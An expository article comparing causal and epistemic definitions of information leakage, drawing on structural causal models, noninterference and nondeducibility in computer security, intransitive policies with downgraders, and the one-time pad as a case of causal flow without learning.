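# When causal information flow and an observer's knowledge come apart

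## Two ways to say that a secret has leaked

Computer scientists call the passage of facts from one part of a system to another information flow, and they study it mostly to find out whether a system keeps its secrets. A secret has leaked in the causal sense if it affected something an outsider can observe, and in the epistemic sense if the outsider now knows more about it than before. Everyday leaks are usually both. When a clerk reads a confidential file aloud and a visitor in the corridor overhears, the clerk's words depend on what the file contains, and the visitor learns it. But encryption, silence and shared causes can produce one kind of leak without the other, so anyone who wants to forbid leaks has to decide which kind to forbid.

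A one-bit secret is enough to show how causal information flow and an observer's knowledge can differ. A closed box contains a secret S, which is 0 or 1. An observer outside knows how the box works, thinks the two values of S are equally likely, and watches a lamp. Her observation O is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off.

Suppose a wire makes the lamp copy S. Flip the secret and the lamp flips, and anyone who sees the lamp has the secret.

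Now suppose the box also contains a coin K, hidden from the observer and tossed once, and the lamp lights only when the coin and the secret differ (written S ⊕ K, with heads as 1 and tails as 0). Flipping the secret without touching the coin still flips the lamp. But the observer learns nothing about the secret from the lamp, because a lit lamp fits S = 1 with tails exactly as well as S = 0 with heads. This is a one-bit version of the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher.

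Next, suppose that no wires connect the secret to the lamp, and that a switch U in another room controls both. Reaching into the box and changing S would not affect the lamp, yet the observer can learn S by looking at the lamp. Finally, suppose that the lamp is controlled instead by a coin C that has no connection with the secret.

| Wiring | Rule | Does flipping S alone change the lamp? | Probability of S = 1 once the lamp lights (1/2 before) | Result |
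|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wire | O := S | yes | 1 | flow with learning |
| Hidden coin | O := S ⊕ K | yes | 1/2 | flow without learning |
| Shared switch | S := U, O := U | no | 1 | learning without flow |
| Separate coin | O := C | no | 1/2 | neither |

### Seeing and setting

The standard definition of "flipping S alone" comes from structural causal models. Such a model has a list of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its immediate causes. An arrow runs from each immediate cause to its effect. In the hidden-coin box, S and K each come from a fair toss and O := S ⊕ K, so the arrows are S → O ← K. In the shared-switch box, U comes from a fair toss, S := U and O := U, so the arrows are S ← U → O, with none between S and O. The sign := works like assignment in a programming language, so with the direct wire the lamp takes its value from the secret,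 not the reverse.

Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas knob and the igniter. The flame still determines how the meat cooks, but nothing about the knob changes, because the arrows into the flame no longer operate. Judea Pearl's notation for setting the secret is do(S = s). It closely resembles the notation for conditional probability, but the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the two operations are fundamentally different.

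Seeing S = s is ordinary conditioning, in which we keep all the equations and discard the cases where S had some other value. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses a garden example to show how this differs from setting S. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, so someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. She can infer neither if she turned the sprinkler on herself, because then the season did not cause it to be on.

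The shared switch has the same structure as the garden. Let U be 1 with probability p. Then

P(O = 1 | S = 1) = 1, but P(O = 1 | do(S = 1)) = p.

An observer who sees that the secret is 1 learns the position of the switch, and so the state of the lamp, but forcing the secret to be 1 doesn't move the switch. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that seeing and forcing give different answers for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Statisticians have long called this inequality confounding, and *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) attributes it to common causes that an analyst has failed to observe or control for.

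In the hidden-coin example, if the coin is left to chance, the lamp lights half the time whether S is set to 1 or 0. The secret therefore has no interventional effect on the lamp, meaning that forcing a value of S does not change the probability distribution of O. An experimenter who repeatedly flipped the secret, with a fresh coin toss each time, and only counted lit lamps would report no flow. But if the coin is held at heads, every flip of S flips the lamp. This is structural dependence: for at least one fixed setting of all the other inputs, a different secret gives a different observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same idea to explain what an arrow in a causal graph means.

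In the table, causal flow means structural dependence, which holds if changing the secret can change the observation while everything that is not an effect of the secret stays the same. If causal flow instead meant an interventional effect, with the coin left random, the hidden coin would belong in the same row as the separate coin, and the example would no longer show flow without learning.

### What counts as learning

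In the strict sense, to learn something is to rule something out. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, define this with possible worlds. They describe a system as the set of its possible runs, each a complete history. At each moment an agent has a local state, which contains everything she has access to, such as the messages she has sent, her keys and perhaps the reading of a clock. She considers possible every moment, in any run, at which her local state is the same as it is now. She knows a fact if it holds at all those moments.

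When the shared-switch lamp lights, the observer knows the secret, because every run consistent with what she observes has S = 1. When the hidden-coin lamp lights, some consistent runs have S = 0 and others have S = 1, so she does not know it. If no message has arrived, that is also part of what she observes, because a local state without a message is still a local state.

This definition misses some serious leaks. In an example from Halpern and O'Neill, Bob picks one of n words at random and types it. Alice's screen normally shows the word, but with a small probability ε a cosmic ray strikes the line and the screen shows a random word instead. Whatever Alice sees, Bob could have typed any of the n words, so she can't rule any out. Yet her probability that Bob typed the word on her screen rises from 1/n to 1 − ε(n − 1)/n. With a thousand words and ε at one percent, it rises from 0.001 to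 about 0.99. It would be unreasonable to say that Bob's word is still secret. Under the second definition, therefore, an observer gains knowledge whenever her probabilities for the secret change.

Mutual information puts a number on the change. It is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one variable from seeing another:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty. For a variable with two values of probability q and 1 − q, the entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Shrink Bob's vocabulary to two words and raise ε to 0.2, and the screen shows the right word nine times in ten. Alice starts with one full bit of uncertainty. After a look at the screen her probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits, although she has ruled out nothing.

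Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when some observations reveal the secret completely. A display that stays blank 999 times in a thousand and otherwise shows a fair secret bit has a mutual information with that bit of only 0.001 bits, but it reveals the bit whenever it isn't blank. Only a value of exactly zero guarantees that no observation the observer could make would change her probabilities.

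Mutual information also has no direction, since I(S; O) always equals I(O; S). It is one bit for both the direct wire and the shared switch, so nobody could use it to tell the two boxes apart.

Under either definition, what an observer learns depends on what she already believes about how the system works. A visitor who wrongly thinks that the direct-wire lamp runs on its own coin learns nothing from looking at it, while someone who has peeked at the hidden coin can read the secret off the lamp. Neither the mistake nor the peek changes the wiring. Causal flow depends only on the box, but knowledge gain also depends on the observer, so the same lamp can leak the secret to one person but not another. The possible-worlds definition also idealizes the observer by assuming that she knows every logical consequence of what she knows, however long the computation would take. Halpern and O'Neill concede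 that security engineers care more about what an agent with limited resources can work out, and they suggest a computational notion of knowledge for that purpose.

### The two readings in computer security

Both readings have had formal versions in computer security since the 1980s. The usual setting has high-level users, whose data needs protection, and low-level users, who must not access it.

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) is the standard reference for the causal version, noninterference, though Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* cites earlier work by Cohen and Feiertag. A system has this property when high-level inputs make no difference to what a low-level observer sees. The test in Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) runs the machine twice from the same initial state, first with a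 sequence of actions and then with every action by the high-level users deleted ("purged") from that sequence. If, for any sequence, a low-level user can get a different output in the second run, information has flowed.

Non-interference depends only on a program's output, so a secret can affect which code runs without interfering. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides, has a program that returns y + y if the secret x is positive and 2 × y otherwise. The value of x decides which line runs, but x does not interfere with the output because both lines return the same value. If the second line returned 3 × y instead, x would interfere.

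The test depends on what would happen under other inputs, not on anyone's beliefs. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that interference is a causal effect in Pearl's sense with the low-level inputs held fixed. For machines that behave randomly, they compare probability distributions over outputs. This brings back the problem of the hidden coin, because the box fails the test if the coin is one of the high-level inputs but passes if it is part of the machine's own random behavior.

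David Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) is the epistemic counterpart. It treats a system as a set of possible worlds, each of which has a low-level and a high-level user's view. The system is secure if, for any two worlds w and w′, some world looks like w to the low-level user and like w′ to the high-level user. The low-level user can then never rule out a high-level possibility. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* states the condition in terms of probability. If H and L are assignments of values to the high-level and low-level parts of the system, then p(H | L) > 0 whenever p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0.

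A program that outputs the sum of two secret numbers x and y meets this condition for x, since any x is possible given a suitable y, even though x interferes with the output. If the program also outputs x − y, it no longer meets the condition, because the two outputs sum to 2x. The Purdue University slides show how weak the condition can be with an example similar to that of Bob and the cosmic ray. A low-level user reads a secret file one letter at a time and gets the true letter 99.9 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. She can never exclude any letter, so the system is secure by Sutherland's definition.

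McLean made a different objection, that nondeducibility captures the sharing of information and not its flow. The condition is symmetric, so it holds from high to low exactly when it holds from low to high. He imagines a system in which a low-level user enters a number, and a high-level user sees it and must then enter a different one. The low-level user now knows one number that the high-level user did not enter. This counts as a leak under nondeducibility, although the only flow was of the low-level user's number to the high-level user.

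Halpern and O'Neill rebuilt the epistemic approach on their account of knowledge. A high-level agent keeps total secrecy if every local state the low-level agent can be in is compatible with every local state the high-level agent can be in. They prove that this is equivalent to the low-level agent never knowing any fact that depends only on the high-level agent's state, except facts that hold at every point of the system. This condition is too strong for almost any real system. If both agents can see a clock, for instance, the low-level agent can exclude every high-level state that occurs only at other times, so they offer weaker versions that allow for this. They also add a probabilistic version, in which the low-level agent's observations must leave her probabilities for the high-level state unchanged. This is in line with Claude Shannon's criterion for ciphers, which requires a secret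 to be equally probable before and after the observation. The example of Bob and the cosmic ray falls far short of that criterion.

### The boundary of an agent

The same choice arises outside computer security, in defining when one agent has violated another's boundary. An agent's boundary is whatever separates its inside from the rest of the world while still letting it perceive and act. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay in a series on AI safety, gives a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border as examples. It divides the world into a living system's interior, its environment, its perceptions and its actions. Perceptions carry influence inward, and actions carry it outward. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through perception, and exfiltration is influence that gets out without passing through action. A secret inside the agent is therefore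 exfiltrated if it reaches an outsider by a route other than the agent's own actions.

In Critch's example of a crossing without a violation, two paramecia open up to each other to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule.

His definition draws on both readings. He describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation, and then measures how far the separation fails with a form of mutual information, which is a statistical quantity. There are decent reasons for using each. In favor of the causal reading, whether a membrane held depends on what got through it, regardless of what an onlooker infers. A causal test also counts only leaks that agents can do something about. In the shared-switch box, no repair to the box would keep the observer from learning S, because nothing comes out of the box. In favor of the statistical reading, people who keep secrets mostly want others not to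 know them. A patient whose diagnosis a stranger worked out from pharmacy receipts would probably still be upset, even though nobody opened the medical file.

The definitions conflict on the two middle rows of the table. Of the two, only the hidden coin is a breach by a causal test, and only the shared switch is a breach by an epistemic test. McLean, writing about computer systems in 1990, held that a true security breach needs both a statistical and a causal dependency, so by his standard neither box has leaked.

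## When causal flow and learning coincide

Requiring both a statistical and a causal dependency, as McLean does, would make little practical difference if the two always occurred together. They do in a large class of systems, which a short probability argument can identify. But "causal dependency" can mean either structural dependence or an interventional effect, so there are three relations between the secret and the observation to compare.

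### Three grades of dependence

Let O := f(S, K), where K now stands for all the other inputs, including hidden coins, and none of these inputs is an effect of the secret. The observation depends structurally on the secret if f(s, k) differs from f(s′, k) for some setting k and some pair of secrets s and s′. The secret has an interventional effect if P(o | do(s)) differs from P(o | do(s′)) for some observation o and some pair of secrets. The secret and the observation are statistically dependent if P(o | s) differs from P(o | s′) under the observer's probabilities, whatever the cause.

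An interventional effect implies structural dependence. P(o | do(s)) is the sum of the probabilities of all settings k for which f(s, k) = o. If changing the secret while k stayed fixed never changed f, the sum would include the same settings for every secret, so P(o | do(s)) would be the same too. The converse is false. In the hidden-coin box, flipping the secret changes which settings are in the sum but not their total probability.

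Engineers run into the gap between causal flow and an observer's knowledge whenever a system encrypts something. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) explains that the classic noninterference test reports a flow from the plaintext to the ciphertext. The paper calls this a false alert and modifies the definition of noninterference to avoid it. The plaintext does affect the ciphertext, so the alert is false only if the test is meant to show whether anyone could infer the plaintext.

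Statistical dependence implies neither of the causal relations, as the shared switch showed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives another example, in which players see only the sum and difference of two dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the probability of a zero difference rises from 1/6 to 1. But if someone misreports the sum as 2, the dice don't change and the probability stays at 1/6.

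A secret can have an interventional effect on an observation and yet be statistically independent of it. The same work describes a treatment governed by two hidden fair coins. Patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they are treated while the first coin is tails and the second is heads. The coins don't match in that second case, so the patients who need the treatment to recover never get it. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. If everyone were treated, three quarters would recover, compared with half if nobody were. If the treatment is the secret and recovery is the observation, an observer learns nothing about the treatment from seeing whether a patient recovers, even though an experimenter would find a large effect.

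| Example | Structural dependence | Interventional effect | Statistical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wire | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden coin | yes | no | no |
| Treatment when coins match | yes | yes | no |
| Shared switch | no | no | yes |

These relations correspond to what Pearl's followers call seeing, doing and imagining. Passive data can reveal a statistical dependence, and an experiment can reveal an interventional effect. Structural dependence concerns what would have happened in the same case, with the same coin toss, if the secret had been different. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that for almost every causal model, data of one kind are not enough to answer some questions of the next kind.

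### When seeing and setting agree

The formulas for seeing and setting differ in only one place. Write [f(s, k) = o] for 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(o | do(s)) = Σₖ P(k) · [f(s, k) = o]

P(o | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) · [f(s, k) = o].

Suppose that anything influencing the secret affects the observation only through the secret. Then the secret s gives no information about the other inputs k, so P(k | s) equals P(k) and the two lines are the same. This condition also excludes flow in the reverse direction. In McLean's example, a high-level user sees a low-level number and must enter a different one, so whatever produced the low-level number influences both the secret and the observation.

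Bayes' rule now gives the observer's new probability for the secret:

P(s | o) = P(s) · P(o | do(s)) / P(o).

No possible observation changes the observer's probabilities exactly when P(o | do(s)) is the same for all the secrets she considers possible. So if she considers every secret possible and knows how the system behaves, she can learn from it exactly when the interventional effect is not zero. Bob's typing is an example, since cosmic rays strike regardless of what he types. In the two-word version, an experimenter who dictated the word would see it on the screen nine times in ten, which matches the probability Alice assigns to the displayed word.

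The hidden-coin box also satisfies the condition, so seeing and setting agree there, and there is a flow only under the structural reading. All three grades agree if, in addition to the condition, the observation depends only on the secret or the observer can also see the other inputs.

A common cause can make learning and causal effect point in opposite directions, as well as create or hide a dependence. In another medical example from *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. Survival would be 25 percent if officials forced the drug on everyone, and 40 percent if they withheld it from everyone. The drug harms people on average, but doctors mostly give it to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helps.

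Causal flow and learning sometimes seem to differ only because part of the observation has been left out. Suppose a separate coin flip sets the lamp, but a guard admits a visitor only when the lamp matches the secret. A visitor who gets in can learn the secret from the lamp, even though the secret has no effect on the lamp. But the secret does affect whether she gets in, so if admission counts as part of what she observes, the secret has an interventional effect on her observation.

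The agreement also fails for an observer who already knows the secret. When she looks at the direct-wire lamp, forcing S to the other value would change what she sees, so the interventional effect is as large as it can be. But she assigns the true value probability 1 both before and after she looks. Her initial uncertainty H(S) is zero, so the mutual information is also zero. The same is true when anyone looks at the lamp a second time. Partial knowledge can also have this result. If the lamp lights only when S = 3, an observer who already knows that S is 1 or 2 learns nothing from it.

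Clarkson, Myers and Schneider object to the usual definition of leakage as a reduction in uncertainty, because an attacker may start from false assumptions. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that S = 0 when in fact S = 1. She then sees a lamp light up, indicating that S = 1, and she knows the lamp is right nine times in ten. Her probability for S = 1 rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent. This brings her closer to the truth, but her uncertainty grows from 0.08 bits to 0.41, so by that measure alone she seems to have lost information. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy of beliefs instead. The definition used here also registers this leak, because it counts any change in her probabilities as a gain in knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish a change toward the truth from a change away from it.

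### Looking for leaks by experiment

Tschantz and colleagues prove that interference is a causal effect by translating a machine that receives a high-level and a low-level input at each step into a structural causal model. The model has a variable for every input and every low-level output at every step, and an equation that computes each output from the inputs so far. The machine has interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of low-level inputs, two different sequences of high-level inputs produce different probability distributions over the low-level outputs. If the machine is deterministic, there is nothing to average over, so this interventional effect is also structural dependence.

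The equivalence is useful to people who can't read a system's code. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to know whether Google used visitors' behavior on the web to choose the ads it showed them. They couldn't use the purge test, which requires two runs from the same initial state, because an outsider can't reset Google. They prove that nobody in this position can be certain that there is interference. Any outputs an analyst sees could have come from a machine that produces those outputs whatever its input, and such a machine has no interference. A similar proof rules out certainty that there is no interference.

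An experiment leaves a small probability of error. The analyst opens many separate browsers, picks some at random to visit, say, car websites, and then collects the ads that every browser receives. Because the browsers are chosen at random, the visits and the ads can't have a common cause. Random assignment therefore satisfies the agreement condition, and a correlation too strong to attribute to chance is evidence that the visits affect the ads.

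To judge how strong is too strong, Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The analyst computes a score, such as the average number of car ads in the chosen browsers minus the average in the others. She then recomputes it for every reshuffling of the results among the browsers. The p-value is the share of reshufflings that score at least as high as the real results. If she chose five of ten browsers, and those five each showed a car ad while the rest showed none, only one of the 252 ways to pick five browsers would score as high, so the p-value would be about 0.004.

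A permutation test doesn't assume that the browsers are independent of each other, and they evidently aren't. In four trials, browsers that ran alone received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads, while browsers that ran alongside seven others received 25, 33, 47 and 52.

Other researchers had already run experiments of this kind. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for characteristically black names brought up more ads with the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white ones. Saikat Guha and colleagues found that a profile presented as a gay man's drew many more ads for nursing schools. Information flows first from the profile to the ad. If a user then clicks the ad, unaware of the connection, a school that knows how the ads are targeted might learn his orientation.

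A positive result shows that Google and its advertisers leak as a combined system. For instance, Google might pass the profile to an advertiser, whose response then changes the ad. A negative result shows much less, because the experiment may have been too small, and no experiment of any size could detect an effect masked by a hidden coin, since such an effect changes no distribution.

### Knowing more than one's sources

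When there are several agents, the rules often restrict the routes information can take. A common arrangement has a high-level agent H, a low-level agent L and a downgrader D, who decides which of H's secrets to release. The policy H → D → L, where an arrow means "may influence", allows H to influence L only through D.

van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, states what such a causal rule should imply about knowledge. Anything an agent knows about others must be distributed knowledge among the agents that may influence it directly. Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members pooled everything they had. More exactly, a fact is distributed knowledge if it holds in every run that looks to each member just like the actual one. The argument for the requirement is that L has no other sources. L may have combined facts from several of them,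 but in this model nobody forgets anything, so the sources must still have the pieces.

The standard definition of security for such policies fails this requirement. The ordinary purge test deletes all of H's actions, which is too strict here because L could then never learn what D had chosen to release. Haigh and Young (1987) proposed the intransitive purge, which deletes only those actions that couldn't have reached L through a chain of allowed influences. In the run h d h, where each letter is an action by the corresponding agent, the ordinary purge for L leaves d. The intransitive purge leaves h d, since D acted after the first h and could have released it. A system is secure by this definition if each agent's observation depends only on the actions that remain after the intransitive purge for that agent.

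Now take two high-level agents with a downgrader each. The policy is H₁ → D₁ → L and H₂ → D₂ → L. Every agent has a display that shows the intransitive purge, for that agent, of everything that has happened so far. The system is secure by construction. Nobody has a clock, so an agent can't tell how long a display stayed unchanged. Compare two runs that differ only in which high-level agent acted first:

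| Agent | Display during h₁ h₂ d₁ d₂ | Display during h₂ h₁ d₁ d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | blank; h₁; h₁ d₁ | blank; h₁; h₁ d₁ |
| D₂ | blank; h₂; h₂ d₂ | blank; h₂; h₂ d₂ |
| L | blank; h₁ d₁; h₁ h₂ d₁ d₂ | blank; h₁ d₁; h₂ h₁ d₁ d₂ |

At the end, L knows which high-level agent acted first. Its only sources are D₁, which knows that h₁ happened, and D₂, which knows that h₂ happened. Each sees the same thing in both runs, so they can't tell the order even by pooling their records. The order appears on L's display when D₂ acts, although D₂ doesn't know that h₁ happened.

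The requirement can rule out harmless systems. Suppose two agents may both influence a third, who watches them act. The third knows who went first, but the other two, with no clocks, may not know it even jointly. To allow such systems, van der Meyden lets the group's pooled information include the order of its own members' actions. The two downgraders still fail the requirement after this change, because d₁ comes before d₂ in both runs. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), later definitions that extend Rushby's version of the intransitive purge to changing policies still misclassify the downgrader example.

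His first repair, TA-security, replaces the purged sequence with a record of what each agent could have been told. The record starts empty, written ε. When an agent v performs an action a, every agent that v may influence, including v itself, adds two items to its record: v's own record up to then, and the fact that a happened. Everyone else's record stays the same. A system is TA-secure if an agent's observation is the same whenever its record is the same. In both runs of the example, L's record ends up as

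((ε, (ε, ε, h₁), d₁), (ε, ε, h₂), d₂).

It contains h₁ as reported by D₁ and h₂ as reported by D₂, but not their order. L's display still differs between the runs, so the system is not TA-secure.

TA-security still lets agents pass on things they haven't seen, as when someone forwards an email attachment without opening it. This is a problem for a downgrader, whose job is to check what goes out. A stricter version, TO-security, lets an agent transmit only what it has observed. However, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that no algorithm can decide TO-security in every case, whereas a computer can check a finite-state system for TA-security in polynomial time.

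Both definitions guarantee a form of the knowledge requirement if the policy has no cycles. With a cycle, L could influence its own sources and end up knowing more than they do by combining what it knows of those effects with what they tell it. The pooled information must also exclude anything a source learned after its latest action, since L can't have received it. TO-security pools what the sources had observed by then, while TA-security pools what the policy would have let them know, so TA-security's guarantee is weaker as a statement about anyone's actual knowledge.

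Conversely, the requirement as it stands does not guarantee security. Van der Meyden gives a system with the policy H → D → L in which L's display shows 0 until D acts. After that it shows 2 if L made the first move of the run and 1 if someone else did. L can therefore distinguish h l d from l h d, although D, who is not permitted to know about L's actions, sees the same thing in both. The system is insecure, but it meets the requirement because what L learns, "H acted before I did", is not purely a fact about other agents.

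The converse holds once facts about others include where their actions fall relative to L's own. The sources' pooled information must then include those positions too, though not which actions L performed. With these changes, and still assuming no cycles, a system is TA-secure or TO-secure exactly when it meets the corresponding knowledge requirement. The proof covers deterministic systems in which actions take effect immediately. Van der Meyden leaves open how to treat systems with delayed messages, where causal influence follows chains of messages.

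When a system involves chance or other nondeterminism, the equivalence may not hold. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, describe a machine that moves, after L's first action, into one of two states that L can't tell apart. In one state, H's action determines whether L next sees 0 or 1. In the other, L may see either, whatever H does. L can never deduce whether H acted, even though H sometimes controls what L sees. The example works only if knowledge means ruling possibilities out. If fair coins made the machine's choices, L would see one of the two values three times in four when H acted and one time in four when H didn't, so L's probabilities would change. To capture causal influence without probabilities, Engelhardt and colleagues require the system to be secure from every state it can reach, not just its initial state.

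They also show that protection against each observer separately may not protect against two who cooperate. In their example, two low-level agents each see a bit that could be 0 or 1 whether or not H has acted. The two bits match if H hasn't acted and differ if H has. Neither agent can deduce anything about H alone, but together they can tell whether H has acted by comparing bits. The same happens with the hidden-coin box if one observer watches the lamp and the other watches the coin.

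## Encrypted messages that carry a secret and teach nothing

The hidden coin scrambles a single bit. Scrambling a longer message takes one coin toss per bit, and the recipient needs to know how every toss landed. In this scheme, called the one-time pad, the sender and recipient agree in advance on a key K, a string of n fair and independent random bits that nobody else knows. To send an n-bit message M, the sender adds K to M bit by bit without carrying, which gives the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K. If M is 1011 and K is 0110, then C is 1101. The recipient adds K to C and gets M back, because adding the same bit twice changes nothing. An eavesdropper sees only C, so M is the secret and C is her observation.

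If the key stays at 0110 and the first bit of the message flips, the ciphertext changes from 1101 to 0101. With the key fixed, any change to the message changes the ciphertext in the same places, just as it would change the output of a direct wire.

Now let the key vary. For any message m and any ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c, and its probability is 2⁻ⁿ. Therefore

P(C = c | do(M = m)) = 2⁻ⁿ for every m and every c,

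and the message has no interventional effect on the ciphertext. The key has no connection with the message, so seeing and setting agree, and Bayes' rule gives

P(m | c) = P(m) · 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(m).

This is true whatever the eavesdropper believed beforehand. If she was 90 percent sure that the message was an order to attack, she is still 90 percent sure after intercepting it.

Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he first wrote up his theory of ciphers in a classified report in 1945 and published it in 1949, with a proof that every theoretically unbreakable cipher must meet the same requirements as the one-time pad. One requirement is that there are at least as many keys as messages. Every message must still be possible after the eavesdropper has seen c, so for every message some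 key must decrypt c to it, and each key decrypts c to only one message. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, far fewer than the roughly 6 × 10⁷⁰ strings of fifty letters. Fifty letters of English in such a cipher usually have only one plausible solution, while fifteen letters usually have many.

### Influence on a pair

Anyone with both the ciphertext and the key can read the message. Setting M to m restricts (C, K) to pairs with c ⊕ k = m, so M affects the pair even though it has no interventional effect on C alone or K alone.

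In *Quantum Causal Influence* (2018), the physicists Cotler, Han and colleagues aim to define cause and effect in quantum systems without assuming a direction of time. Their measure is based on how much an intervention in one place can change the result of a measurement in another. For the one-time pad, it is zero from the message to the ciphertext or the key alone, but positive from the message to both together, which they call non-local causal influence.

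But Cotler and colleagues also point out that whenever people use a pad, the key has some particular value, and for that value the message influences the ciphertext by itself. The uniform distribution over keys describes the eavesdropper's knowledge rather than the actual state of the world. They conclude that non-local influence of this kind can't occur in a classical universe that starts in a fully definite state. It can occur in a quantum universe, because entanglement allows a whole system to be in a definite state while its parts are not.

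So the result that M has no interventional effect on C depends on what the key's probabilities stand for. The result is partly about the eavesdropper if they stand for her ignorance, and about the pad if they stand for physical chance. Structural dependence involves no probabilities, so it doesn't raise this problem.

### The flow in bits

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, wanted a measure of information flow that, unlike mutual information, is causal. They compare the task to tracking a river by adding dye. A small amount of dye shows where the water goes, but information doesn't add up as water does, so injecting a little and watching where it turns up would not measure the flow in the undisturbed system. They therefore calculate the flow from Pearl's interventions. For the pad, with the key set from outside (they say "imposed"), the formula is

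I(M → C | do(K)) = Σₖ P(k) Σₘ P(m | do(k)) Σ_c P(c | do(m), do(k)) · log₂ R,

where R is P(c | do(m), do(k)) divided by its average over messages, Σₘ′ P(m′ | do(k)) · P(c | do(m′), do(k)).

In this example, a one-bit message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If nobody imposes the key, all the terms in k drop out. Each ciphertext then has probability 1/2 for either message, so its average probability over the two messages is also 1/2. R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flow is 0 bits. If someone imposes the key, the message fixes the ciphertext. The ciphertext that occurs has probability 1 for the actual message but 1/2 on average, so R is 2 and the flow is 1 bit.

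The measure also depends on how varied the messages are. If the message is 1 nine times in ten, the flow with the key imposed is 0.47 bits, the entropy of the message. If the sender always sends the same message, the flow is zero, even though a different message would still produce a different ciphertext.

Imposing a variable can also create a flow. In an example from Ay and Polani, a fair bit W is copied to X and Y, and Z := X ⊕ Y. Z is always 0, whatever anyone does to W alone. But if someone imposes Y, Z varies with W, and the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. Y is an effect of W, so imposing Y breaks one of two links that had canceled each other. In the pad, by contrast, the key is not an effect of the message, and imposing the key only exposes a dependence that exists anyway. Structural dependence holds fixed only what the secret doesn't affect, so there is a causal flow in the pad and none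 from W to Z.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, object that Ay and Polani's measure can miss an important link. Suppose a careless sender using the pad encrypts a copy of the key as the message. The ciphertext is then all zeros. The flow is zero without the key imposed, as before, and it is also zero with the key imposed, because fixing the key fixes the message too. Yet without the link from message to ciphertext, the ciphertext would not be all zeros.

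They instead imagine cutting the wire that carries the message into the encryption device and feeding the open end random bits with the message's usual distribution. The strength of the link is how far apart the distributions of the system's behavior are before and after the cut, measured in bits by relative entropy. With a fair one-bit message, the true ciphertext has probability 1 given the message and the key before the cut and 1/2 afterwards, so the strength is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

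| Measure, for a one-bit message | Independent message | Message copied from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of M and C | 0 | 0 |
| Ay and Polani's flow, key not imposed | 0 | 0 |
| Ay and Polani's flow, key imposed | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of the link, by cutting | 1 | 1 |

With the ordinary pad, an eavesdropper who sees only the ciphertext C could not tell whether anyone had cut the wire, because C looks like a fair coin flip either way.

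### Prediction and synergy

Researchers who study brains or markets often can't intervene in them, so many use transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. Transfer entropy from a time series X to a time series Y is the mutual information between X's past and Y's present, given Y's past. It measures how much X's history improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own history.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that people confuse how much knowing the source helps to predict the target with how much changing the source would alter it. They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their own and their neighbors' states. Between neighboring cells in one direction, the average transfer entropy, which measures prediction, was 0.080 bits, and Ay and Polani's information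 flow, which measures causal effect, was 0.523 bits. Much of the row was repeating a regular pattern, so each cell's own past was enough to predict it, but changing its neighbor would still have changed it.

Ay and Polani give a starker example. Two bits start out different, and each copies the other at every step, so both alternate between 0 and 1. Each bit's past predicts its future perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero, but the causal flow is 1 bit. If each bit instead ignored the other and inverted itself, the record would be the same, but the causal flow would be zero.

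Encryption creates a further difficulty, which *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) shows with two examples. In one, two streams of fair random bits determine a third: Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁. This is a one-time pad in continuous use, with X as the message and Y as the key. The transfer entropy from X to Z is zero, which underestimates X's influence. It rises to 1 bit when also conditioned on the key's past, but the transfer entropy from Y to Z likewise rises to 1 bit when conditioned on the message's past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither stream alone. Conditioning on a variable can add dependence, although people tend to think of it as subtracting that variable's influence.

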